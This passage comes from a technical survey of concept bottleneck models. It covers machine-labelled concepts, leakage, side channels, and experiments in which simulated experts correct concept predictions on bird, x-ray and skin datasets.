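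LaBo scored 0.27 on the birds, whereas its developers reported 81% accuracy on the same dataset. The low score shows how much these systems can depend on a long list of concepts. Debole and colleagues note that the published versions use machine-written lists of up to ten thousand concepts, which can preserve more information about the label, but they blame LaBo's low score mainly on its lack of an image network trained on birds.

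*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) also found that species accuracy can be similar even when concept accuracy differs widely. It tested concept scores against per-image bird labels for all 312 attributes. CLIP's scores had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, barely better than chance, while a simple predictor trained on the human labels, using the same image features, reached 0.86 to 0.88. Both kinds of score led to similar species accuracy.

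They also checked the concepts each model used for a photograph against those the annotator had marked as present. Their most accurate model, which used CLIP scores, named 83.2% of the birds correctly, but it used about 51 concepts per photograph, of which only 15.3%, or about eight, were correct. Another model, which used the trained predictor, named 77.5% of the birds correctly and used about 11 concepts per photograph, of which 54% were correct.

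Part of the accuracy may come from how these models select concepts. A separate layer uses the full image features to select concepts for each photograph. The pattern of selected concepts can therefore carry information about the species even when the concept scores are close to random.

### When two linear layers bypass the concepts

Machine-labelled models can also be accurate because of simple algebra. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in many of them both g and f are linear. A fixed network turns the image into a list of features z, g multiplies the features by a matrix W_c to get concept scores, and f multiplies the scores by another matrix W_f:

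ŷ = W_f W_c z = Wz

The product of the two matrices is a single matrix W, so the whole model is an ordinary linear classifier on the image features. Suppose there are two features, and the scores are "wing" = z₁ + z₂ and "beak" = z₁ − z₂. Half the sum of the scores is z₁ and half their difference is z₂, so f can recover both features and weight them in any way, whatever the scores are called. The same is true of larger models if they have as many linearly independent scores as features. With fewer scores, f loses some information about the features, but arbitrary scores can still preserve much of it.

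Tapli and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters such as "hboxpfschan" and, separately, with words from an article on Roman law. On ImageNet100, which has 100 kinds of object, linear models using either set still exceeded 85% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues' random pixel concepts had also predicted digits well, but those were at least computed from the images, while a random string describes nothing in the picture.

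Their remedy is to make g non-linear by placing a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers. With random words in place of relevant concepts, accuracy then fell by about 25 points from 85.5%. That leaves roughly 60%, far above the 1% expected from guessing. The ReLU stops the layers from merging into one matrix, but the concept scores can still carry information unrelated to their names. Tapli and colleagues say their models still need testing for leakage.

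They also propose checking a list of concepts before training. They take the 100 concepts that score highest for an image, convert the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum for 100 concepts is ln 100, or 4.61. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much narrower on the bird dataset (4.31 and 4.55), even though people had chosen the bird attributes. The check depends on the vision-language model's scores, so it may undervalue good concepts that the model can't recognise.

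### The remaining accuracy gap

Non-linear models still trail a linear classifier trained directly on the same image features. On ImageNet100, Tapli and colleagues' basic version reached 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for the direct classifier. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, it reached 33.6%, compared with 47.3%. Training f to match both the true labels and the direct classifier's outputs raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and 35.4% on Places365.

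The choice of models affected accuracy more than this change to training. Taking concept scores from SigLIP, another vision-language model, raised accuracy on ImageNet100 to 90.1% with the same image network. With a stronger image network as well, the bottleneck reached 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for the direct classifier.

Joint training can also nearly close the gap. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) trained a bottleneck to sort news articles into categories from an image and a short text. A language model wrote the list of concepts, and similarity scores supplied the concept labels. The joint model reached 98.1%, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck.

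They then used Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores to examine individual concepts. The concepts that g predicted worst leaked the most information about the category and also tended to leak information about one another. Predictions were judged against the machine's similarity scores, which may be wrong. To address the leakage, Moreau and colleagues add a loss that penalises any difference between the label information in a predicted concept and that in its annotation. They also replace the single weight between each concept and category with a learned curve, so that f can fit more complex relationships without relying on leaked information. They report that the combination gives the best balance of task accuracy, concept accuracy and leakage among the methods they compared.

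Another approach is to let the network supply the concepts and name them afterwards. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal values as a small number of active units drawn from a large pool. It adds units to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing those that best explain where the bottleneck still disagrees with a standard model. The finished bottleneck model stays close to the standard model's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier annotation-free methods. Training uses no concept labels, so label noise can't affect it, but the names may be wrong. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check them, which is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

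## Experiments that correct concepts at test time

A person can also check the model's predicted value for a concept on a single input and correct it. A bottleneck is useful for oversight only if such corrections improve the predicted label. Researchers mostly test this by simulation, replacing predicted concept values with the test data's concept labels, a few at a time, and recording how the task error changes.

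### Correcting the knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues corrected the knee concepts in a fixed order. They set the order on validation data by correcting each concept alone and ranking the concepts by how much the grade predictions improved. On the test x-rays, correcting the top two concepts lowered the root mean squared error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Most of these corrections come from a single radiologist's ratings. Similar networks agree with the consensus grade about as well as individual radiologists do, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They add that confirming this would require careful studies with people.

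Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the sequential and joint models, but it did best with all ten concepts corrected. This fits the mismatch described earlier, since corrections make the input of f more like the data f was trained on in the independent model and less like the data it was trained on in the other two.

The effect of correcting concepts also depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on the knee data, correcting the joint model's concepts slightly increased its error. The bottleneck units no longer matched the concepts closely enough for replacing them with the true values to improve f's predictions.

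Replacing the three-layer f with a single linear layer hardly changed accuracy before correction, but it made corrections less effective. This happened even in the independent model, where f learns from true concept values and so has no mismatch to overcome. Koh and colleagues leave this unexplained. One possible reason is that the grade depends on thresholds and combinations of features, which a linear layer can only approximate. Errors in the predicted concepts may hide this misfit until they are corrected.

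### Correcting the bird photographs

On the bird task, Koh and colleagues corrected groups of related concepts in random order. The error fell substantially only after they had corrected several groups, probably because many corrections were irrelevant to the bird being classified. The independent model again improved the most, while the joint model, which passes logits to f, did not improve.

Koh and colleagues suspected that their percentile rule for correcting logits made corrections less effective, so they also corrected the joint model that passes probabilities, where a correction sets a concept to 0 or 1. This model started 2.5 points less accurate than the logit model but responded better to corrections. This doesn't show that the percentile rule was the cause, because passing probabilities also makes leaked information harder for f to use.

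Havasi and colleagues found a sharper difference between models on the bird task and on their hospital task. Soft independent models and hard models improved as more concepts were corrected, while soft sequential and soft joint models got worse and still mislabelled many cases after every concept had its true value. The concept sets in both tasks are complete, so missing concepts can't be the reason. Havasi and colleagues attribute the errors to leakage, since replacing a score with 0 or 1 erases any other information f was using from it.

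Other experiments give mixed evidence on how general this is. Koh and colleagues' sequential bird model improved with corrections. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) corrected a joint bird model that passes probabilities, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 98.0%. They had chosen its settings by measuring validation accuracy over a series of corrections, which favors models that respond well to them. Joint training can therefore produce a correctable model, but a designer who tunes only for uncorrected accuracy may not get one.

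Independent training doesn't guarantee a good response to corrections either. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that independent models responded poorly on the PBC dataset and attributes this to severe leakage. That explanation is surprising, because an f trained only on true concepts can't have learned to use leaked information.

### How one correction can change other concepts

In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves the other concept predictions unchanged. Havasi and colleagues' hard autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one after another, can update the rest. It responded best to corrections on both of their datasets.

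The model draws many lists of concept values, holding the corrected concept at its true value in each. It predicts each later concept from the values before it, so those predictions take the correction into account. To make the earlier concepts reflect the correction too, the model weights each list by the probability it would have given the corrected value, based on the photograph and the earlier draws in that list.

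Suppose half of the concept lists the model samples include webbed feet, and a person then confirms that the bird has a hooked bill. If the model assigns a hooked bill a probability of 0.1 for birds with webbed feet and 0.9 for birds without them, lists with webbed feet get a weight of 0.1 and lists without them get 0.9. The probability of webbed feet falls from 0.5 to 0.1 without anyone correcting it.

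The class-level bird labels favour this method here too, since a few corrections can nearly identify the species.

### Partly corrected concepts

Partial corrections give f a mixture of true values and predictions. Galliamov and colleagues found that soft joint models lost accuracy midway through a series of random group corrections, which they attribute to leakage, while models trained with a penalty on the information that concepts keep about the input improved steadily.

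*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* measures more directly how mixing corrected and uncorrected concepts affects accuracy. The model has several label predictors that use the first 8, 16, 32 or more concepts in a fixed order. After 16 concepts were corrected, the predictor that uses only those 16 was 88.7% accurate, while the predictor that uses all 112, including 96 uncorrected predictions, was 83.0% accurate. After 32 corrections, the 32-concept predictor was 98.5% accurate and the 112-concept predictor 91.9%. Including the uncorrected predictions therefore lowered accuracy, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between soft predictions and hard corrections.

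### Choosing which concept to correct

A person's time is limited, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared random order with several rules for choosing the next concept to correct. The simplest rule picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. On the bird dataset, halving the task error took 12 corrections with this rule and 43 in random order.

Uncertainty alone can waste a correction, because f may give an uncertain concept almost no weight. Another rule therefore estimates how much the answer would change the prediction. If g gives a concept the probability p, the rule computes

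score = (1 − p) × D(prediction if absent, current prediction) + p × D(prediction if present, current prediction)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This rule worked best on a set of skin photographs, although its lead over random order was smaller than the gain on the birds.

Chauhan and colleagues combine uncertainty, influence and cost:

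score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

They tune the three weights on validation data. On chest x-rays, they set the cost of a concept at 1, 3 or 10 depending on how hard it is to label, since only some findings need a radiologist. On the bird, chest x-ray and knee datasets, their method beat both random order and the best fixed order they could find. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's summary gives 5–10% after five corrections and its results section gives 20–25%.

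The bird results depend heavily on what counts as one correction. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts, such as every wing-colour concept at once, halving the error took 7 of the 28 groups with the uncertainty rule and 11 in random order. That is a much smaller advantage than when they corrected concepts one at a time, which took 12 corrections with the rule and 43 in random order. If a person can report a wing's colour in one answer, the group figures are more realistic.

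A hospital could also divide its corrections unevenly across many images instead of making the same number on each. Shin and colleagues found that this usually reduced the error more, because difficult images received more corrections. The computation adds little time to the labelling. A person took about 0.7 seconds to label one bird concept, and even the rule that tries both answers for all 112 concepts needs only about 7 milliseconds of extra computation.

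No rule for choosing which concept to correct next was best everywhere. Picking the concept expected to most reduce uncertainty about the label did worse than random order on bird models trained sequentially or jointly. The uncertainty rule, which picks the concept g is least sure of, lost much of its advantage on very noisy synthetic data, probably because g's confidence no longer showed where its mistakes were.

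Another problem is that the simulations can supply answers that a person looking at the photograph might have to guess, because the dataset's labels describe the species. Chauhan and colleagues illustrate their method with a bird whose wings are closed and whose tail is in shadow. A fixed order of questions covers the bill shape and wing colour, which are visible, but their method selects the wing shape and the colour under the tail, which are not.

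### When true concepts make predictions worse

Shin and colleagues also compared the training schemes and found, as Koh and colleagues had, that independent models generally gained the most from corrections. On the bird dataset, correcting every concept reduced the error to zero, but this is an easy test because the concept labels are assigned by class.

SkinCon, a dataset of 3,230 skin photographs, is harder. The task is to separate benign from malignant conditions using 22 concepts. Shin and colleagues averaged the error rates of the two classes because one class makes up 87% of the images. With every concept corrected, the error was still about 29%, compared with 50% for always predicting the same class.

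For sequential and joint models on this dataset, correcting concepts increased the error no matter which rule chose the concepts. Shin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 5, and none helped. They suggest that the concepts are too limited and that leakage may be involved. If a model's concept scores contain useful information that the true concepts lack, correcting the scores removes that information.

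The bird photographs show a similar pattern without majority voting, which gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. When Shin and colleagues used each photograph's original labels, correcting concepts chosen at random or by uncertainty did not reduce the error. Even correcting g's largest mistakes first, which requires knowing the correct concept labels, stopped helping after about ten concepts.

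After training on such labels, correcting every concept lowers a sequential model's accuracy from about 40% to about 30%, and a joint model's from about 70% to about 15%. An independent model overfits so badly that it is almost always wrong without corrections, but corrections raise its accuracy to between 40% and 50%.

These results are less surprising because the original labels contain little information about the species. The best classifier in the earlier audit of these labels reached only 37.5% accuracy, so replacing a 70%-accurate joint model's scores with the labels is likely to lower its accuracy.

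### Hidden body parts and unusual birds

Shin and colleagues identify two common practices that distort the bird results. The first is Koh and colleagues' rule of setting every concept for a hidden body part to 0, which keeps the model from receiving information that a person could not see. But 0 means "absent", so if a black tern's wings are out of view, this correction marks its wings as not black.

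Shin and colleagues measured the damage on photographs for which g had predicted every concept correctly, so true corrections would change nothing. Setting hidden concepts to 0 raised the error to more than seven times its original level, and they advise against doing this. Copying in the species' usual value would avoid the false information but give the model an answer that isn't in the photograph. Leaving g's prediction alone avoids both problems.

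The second practice is majority voting. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones, and majority voting labels them all "black". A model that correctly reports white underparts may then get the species wrong, and a person can fix the prediction only by entering the wrong colour. Majority voting makes corrections look more effective on average, but it makes truthful corrections harmful for unusual birds.

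Shin and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen with people. If race were a concept in a model that predicts occupations, and most physicians in the training data were white, the model might classify an Asian physician correctly only after someone entered the wrong race.

### Corrections on corrupted images

A person's help may matter most when an image differs from the training data, for example because the scan is noisy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by setting as many as 10% of the colour values in each bird photograph to their minimum or maximum. They corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts in several models, two of which appear in the table. The plain model is the joint bottleneck described above, and the other adds a side channel.

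| Concept groups corrected | Plain model, clean images | Plain model, noisy images | Side-channel model, clean images | Side-channel model, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 38.3% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 18.7% |
| 60% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

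Once a person has corrected every concept, the plain model is equally accurate on clean and noisy images because its f takes only the concepts as input. Correcting 40% of the groups already recovers most of the lost accuracy, which is the more informative result.

In the side-channel model, the noise still reaches the label after every correction, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. The same model without the side channel reached about 84% on both clean and noisy images, so the side channel probably causes the gap.

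The same problem affects concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The model uses the image to compute one list for "present" and another for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Both lists still carry information from the image, including the effects of the noise.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that a partly corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that receives only the corrected concepts. The Matryoshka model's 112-concept predictor fell short of this standard even on ordinary images, because the predictor that used only the 16 corrected concepts was more accurate.

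Their own model, MixCEM, tries to meet the standard by limiting the image information when g is uncertain. It represents each concept as

fixed part + (1 − H) × part computed from the image

where H is the entropy of g's prediction, scaled from 0 for certainty to 1 for a probability of 0.5. Noisy images tend to make g less certain, which shrinks the second part. Training also removes that part at random, so f learns to work without it. When they shrank test images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than earlier embedding models.

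The method depends on g becoming uncertain when an image is unusual. If g were confidently wrong, the second part would stay in place. The simulated expert also reads every concept perfectly, however noisy the image is. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may fail if an image is too damaged for a real expert to read a concept and correct it.

### What an error-free corrector leaves out

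People who correct concepts make mistakes, and a model that responds strongly to true values will usually respond strongly to false ones too. The model in *REC-CBM* (2026) grades students' written answers, using judgements on each item of a marking guide as its concepts. Replacing those judgements with the true ones improved the grading, while random or deliberately wrong ones made it worse. Because the model allows for errors in its concept predictions, it is more robust without corrections but gains less from true ones.

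A correction helps on average only when the person is more accurate than g on that concept. This condition is hard to meet on the bird data, where Koh and colleagues' concept predictors matched about 97% of the class-level labels and the online workers' labels matched only about 82%. If workers like these replaced every prediction with their own judgement, concept accuracy measured against the class-level labels would fall. Part of the gap comes from traits that the photographs hide, but a person correcting the model in practice would have the same difficulty.

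Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept increased the task error on the birds by 25%. Correcting only the concepts g is least certain about would limit the damage, since g is most often wrong there, but people may also find those concepts the hardest to judge. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), corrections by real people often lowered a model's accuracy.

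## Experiments with missing concepts, and the case for allowing leakage

Even a person who never makes a mistake can correct only the concepts in the model's list. Many of the experiments so far used concept lists that nearly determine the label, but such lists are rare outside benchmarks. To study incomplete lists, researchers delete concepts from the training data and retrain the models.

### Removing concepts from training

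Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, cut the bird dataset from 112 concepts to 22 and the AwA2 animal dataset from 85 to 9. They also trained a linear classifier on the true values of the remaining concepts, to measure how well a linear f could do if g made no mistakes. The concept embedding model, described earlier, also lets f use information from the image that the concepts don't record. The table gives task accuracy.

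| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck with hard concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Standard model | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

The hard bottleneck lost 22 points on the birds and 24 on the animals, but for different reasons. On the animals, even the true concepts give only 76.2% accuracy, so missing information explains most of the loss. On the birds, the 22 true concepts still give 84.9%, so much of the shortfall comes from g's errors. These errors probably do more harm with 22 concepts than with 112, because f has fewer other traits to use when g gets one wrong.

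Missing concepts reduce the accuracy of independent models the most. Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft models on varying numbers of bird concepts and found that the schemes that limit leakage lost the most accuracy. Unlike a sequential or joint f, an independent f can't learn to use leaked information in place of the missing concepts.

### A side channel that users can switch off

Havasi and colleagues fill the gaps with a side channel. Alongside the labelled concepts c, their model predicts extra yes-or-no values z from the input, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the birds, and f receives both. Nobody labels the extra values. The model learns them because they help to predict the label:

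maximise log p(c | x) + log E[ p(y | c, z) ], with z drawn from p(z | x)

In the second term, c is the true list of concepts. The label predictor f therefore learns to combine these concepts with whatever z adds, and repeating a concept in z helps little because f already has it.

Havasi and colleagues removed groups of concepts from both tasks. With the side channel, their hard autoregressive model matched the accuracy of a soft joint model trained on the same concepts. They conclude that the side channel captures the information that the joint model leaks. This result is consistent with that conclusion, but two models can be equally accurate while using different information.

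Corrections still worked with the side channel, although Koh and colleagues had worried that it might carry the label itself and make them useless. On the hospital task, corrections worked as well as in a model trained on every concept. On the birds, they were less effective when the model had only one or two groups of concepts, but they soon caught up as Havasi and colleagues added more. Training on the hospital task took about 19 times as long as for a soft model, partly because the model predicts its concepts one after another.

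Users can also switch the side channel off. A small extra network learns to estimate z from the concepts alone, and f averages its predictions over those estimates. Accuracy then falls to that of a model without a side channel, but the prediction depends only on the named concepts.

The same network provides an estimate of how complete the concepts are. Havasi and colleagues define the completeness score as

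C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x)

This is the information the concepts give about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the input give together. It equals 1 when the concepts meet the completeness condition described earlier. To estimate the numerator, they take the entropy of the label and subtract the model's average label loss when it predicts z from the concepts. For the denominator, they subtract the loss when it predicts z from the input. With 200 equally common species, the entropy is ln 200, or 5.30. If the losses were 1.5 and 0.5, the score would be 3.8/4.8, or 0.79.

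If the side channel z misses useful information in the input, the denominator is too small and the concepts look more complete than they are. On the bird dataset, the score reached 1 before predictions from the true concepts had reached their best accuracy. Havasi and colleagues explain that some concepts, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help identify the species but aren't visible in the photograph. Adding these concepts improves predictions from the true concepts without changing the score.

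### Concept embedding models and random corrections

Concept embedding models let more information through by giving each concept more room. In the bird task, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, use 16 numbers for each concept's "present" list, ĉᵢ⁺, and 16 for its "absent" list, ĉᵢ⁻. From the two lists the network estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and then mixes them:

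ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

A correction sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, so only one list remains in the mix.

A procedure called RandInt trains the model to respond to corrections. During training, it sets each concept to its true value with 25% probability. When a concept is corrected, errors in predicting the label change only the list that matches the true value. RandInt also trains f on inputs that mix corrected and predicted concepts.

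With all 112 bird concepts, the concept embedding model classified 77.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.0% for a soft joint model and 73.4% for a standard model. With a random quarter of the concepts, it still reached 76.8%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built an incomplete task from celebrity photographs, in which eight facial attributes define 256 classes but the models get labels for only six of the attributes. On this task, accuracy was 30.6% for the concept embedding model, 25.1% for the soft joint model and 26.8% for the standard model.

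They compared it with a joint model whose bottleneck is the same size but whose extra units aren't tied to any concept. This model was about as accurate on the incomplete tasks, reaching 77.2% on the reduced bird task and 30.2% on the faces. But correcting its concepts had little effect, and adding RandInt didn't help. Extra capacity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model responds to corrections, which also depends on where that capacity is and what f is trained on.

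*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises RandInt for treating every concept as equally likely to need correcting and for penalising a wrong label equally however many corrections came before it. The paper's alternative learns which concepts to ask about and penalises wrong labels more heavily after more corrections.

The extra capacity may also increase leakage. In a single training run, Skirzyński and colleagues measured concept-task leakage of 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck.

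### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in the 2026 position paper that some leakage is necessary, whereas most of the work described so far treats it as a fault. Real concept lists are rarely complete, so a model that can't use information from outside them can't be accurate. Generating concepts by machine doesn't solve the problem, because it works only for concepts that people can put into words and that a general-purpose model can recognize. Models built this way also still tend to be less accurate than standard networks.

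The paper therefore separates harmful leakage from benign leakage. It divides each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which a correction leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

Here R is all the residuals together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the residuals to hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack. Localisation requires the correctable part of a concept to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. Suppose wing colour helps to identify a bird, but the residuals also encode wing colour. The correctable part then adds nothing new, so localisation fails, and correcting it may not change f's prediction.

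To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint objective:

L = L_Y + λ L_C + λ_int L_int

L_int is the label loss when every concept is set to its true value and the residuals still come from the input. Computing it takes only one more pass through f, and this added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

A short derivation connects L_int to sufficiency. If f is flexible enough and the loss is cross-entropy, the lowest possible L_int for a given set of residuals is

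H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

Training can't change H(Y|C), which depends only on the concept labels, so lowering L_int means raising I(Y;R|C). The residuals are sufficient when I(Y;R|C) reaches its upper bound, I(Y;X|C).

A plain bottleneck has no residuals, so L_int is the label loss on the true concepts, which is what an independent f minimises. As λ_int grows without limit, f therefore becomes the independent f. However, g still learns from label errors through L_Y unless λ is also very large, so independent training is only partly a limiting case.

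L_int doesn't enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Since L_int supplies the true wing colour in a known place, reading it there is simpler than encoding it again in the residuals. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with L_int but no concept loss, inserting the true concepts into 22 chosen units when computing L_int. The network became responsive to corrections, and those units predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%.

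### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main test used the same reduced bird task, with 22 concepts in 7 groups. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independent model with a joint model that had 500 free units and L_int. The joint model named 73.3% of the birds correctly, and the independent model named 47.6%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

Corrections also improved the model with free units. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected, so it was combining the corrections with information from outside the concept list. Without L_int, the large free channel had made corrections ineffective.

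Marcou and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found the same pattern in a different design. With 500 free units and no L_int, correcting concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. With 20 free units and L_int, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 68.2% to above 90%. Their model also learns how concepts and free units vary together for each image, so correcting a concept shifts the free units that depend on it. In most other designs, the free units do not change, even when a correction makes their values implausible.

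L_int helps less when the extra information is in the concept scores themselves. On the AwA2 task with nine concepts, soft joint models trained with L_int started out more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy fell as corrections overwrote the leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the free units at random during training on a dataset of 717 kinds of scene with about 20 images each. This was meant to keep the units from memorising individual images and to make f rely on the concepts.

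Espinosa Zarlenga checked whether the leaky bird model uses concepts as the leak-free independent model does by comparing the weights in f, which is linear in both. For each species, the paper lists the five units with the largest weights. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of its five with the independent model, compared with 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starts. A model with free units but no L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Agreement was similar for longer lists, and the paper concludes that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the independent model.

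### What the largest weights leave out

The overlap shows that f gives its largest weights to the expected concepts, but the other units may still matter a lot in total. In a linear f, each unit adds its weight multiplied by its value to a species' score. Five concepts with a weight of 1 each add at most 5 in total, while 500 free units with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1 each add 50 in total, even though none of them is among the five units with the largest weights.

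The two models' accuracies, 73.3% and 47.6%, differ by almost 26 points, so the models must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs. Most of the difference probably comes from the free units, because the models' concept predictions are about equally good and their largest weights are nearly the same.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this dependence more directly. Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predicted labels that stay the same when the side channel's values are replaced with values that don't depend on the input. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were complete and f was flexible enough to use them.

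They then added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. In a linear model that predicts from a photograph whether a celebrity is young, this moved much of the total weight from the side channel to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy barely changed, at 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The scores are harder to compare, because the penalised models learn a replacement value for the side channel, while the others use its average. An average may be unlike any input f was trained on, so using it could change the prediction for reasons other than dependence on the side channel.

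Debot and Marra also show that the completeness score can't detect this dependence. If the concepts determine the label, the side channel can compute the label from the image and pass it to f, which can then give every concept a weight of zero. The completeness score is still 1 because the side channel adds no information beyond the concepts, even though the prediction doesn't use them. A model can also respond well to corrections and still depend heavily on its side channel.

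When f is too simple for the task, the model can rely mostly on the side channel even if no concept is missing. In one of their tasks, the models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the identities of the digits. Models whose f was linear in the concepts were accurate only when they depended on the side channel.

Switching the side channel off at random during training also encourages f to use the concepts, but doing so only occasionally isn't enough when many concepts are missing. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models trained with the side channel off 10% of the time no longer met the paper's standard for interpretability once about 40% of the concepts were removed.

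### Corrections made a few at a time

L_int trains the model with every concept corrected, while a person usually corrects only a few. Verghese and colleagues, again including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that corrections can increase the label loss by any amount even when sufficiency holds almost exactly and localisation holds exactly. The 2026 position paper had already acknowledged that the two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on f, and the proof makes this precise. Verghese and colleagues also test L_int experimentally.

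They trained models with free units on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 reduced the average label loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point. They suggest that a mixture of corrected concepts, uncorrected concepts and unchanged free units can be unlike any input f was trained on.

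To prevent this, they add another penalty, L_mono. It takes a random set of corrected concepts, corrects one more and penalises the model if the label loss rises:

L_mono = E[ max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it) ]

With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%. The harm was small even with L_int alone, where the average loss at the worst stage rose by 0.0054, compared with 0.0004 with both terms. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. L_int raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding L_mono lowered it to 0.146.

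### Whether a partial explanation is enough

The objection to all these designs is that leakage defeats the purpose of a bottleneck, which people accept so that they can see what a prediction is based on. Havasi and colleagues argue that, when concept scores leak, a user would need detailed knowledge of g to understand why a small change in "fur" changes the prediction from cat to dog. Debot and Marra extend the objection to side channels, because nobody has linked the extra units to meanings that people know.

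Part of the disagreement is about what to call leakage. Havasi and colleagues think their side channel avoids leakage because the named concepts stay clean. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the same channel as leakage, but calls it benign if it meets the two conditions. Both accept extra information that stays separate from the concepts, and both want corrections to keep working.

In reply to the objection, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, a leak-free model explains no more than a leaky one. The leak-free model can name at most the same 22 concepts, and it is much less accurate. Human experts also give partial explanations, and people still find them useful.

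This reply works if the explanation is meant to show why the bird belongs to its species, because neither model has concepts for the missing traits. It is weaker if the explanation is meant to show why the model gave its answer. In a leak-free model, the 22 concept values determine the answer, so a user can recompute it and trace a mistake to a wrong concept value or to f. The leaky model can assign different species to two photographs with the same 22 scores, and the concepts don't explain the difference.

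A side channel also gives the input a route to the label that correcting the concepts can't block. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful when inputs change, but treats the related problem of learning misleading patterns as a general weakness of neural networks. However, in the earlier experiments on noisy bird photographs, correcting every concept removed the effect of the noise from the model with a strict bottleneck but not from the one with a side channel.

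A list of concepts also doesn't show how partial it is, because it looks the same whether the free units decided the answer or changed nothing. The completeness score and the Sidechannel Independence Score are each averaged over a whole dataset, so a radiologist can't use them to judge whether to trust the explanation for a particular x-ray. A model whose side channel can be switched off could show its answer with and without the side channel for each input. If the answers differed, the user would know that the named concepts were not enough to produce the model's answer. Matching answers would suggest that the explanation was complete but wouldn't prove it, because the side channel could still have changed the model's confidence.

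## Tests of whether concept scores are faithful explanations

Concept scores can all be correct and still give a wrong explanation of a prediction. The label may depend on more than the displayed scores, for example when the model uses a side channel or leaked information. A score may also be based on the wrong evidence, as when a model predicts a red tail because it has identified the species from the bird's head.

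Independent training stops f from learning to use leaked information, but it doesn't control which part of the image g uses. The concept loss only measures whether g's concept predictions are correct. If every red-tailed bird in the training set also has a distinctive head, g can correctly predict "red tail" from either the tail or the head.

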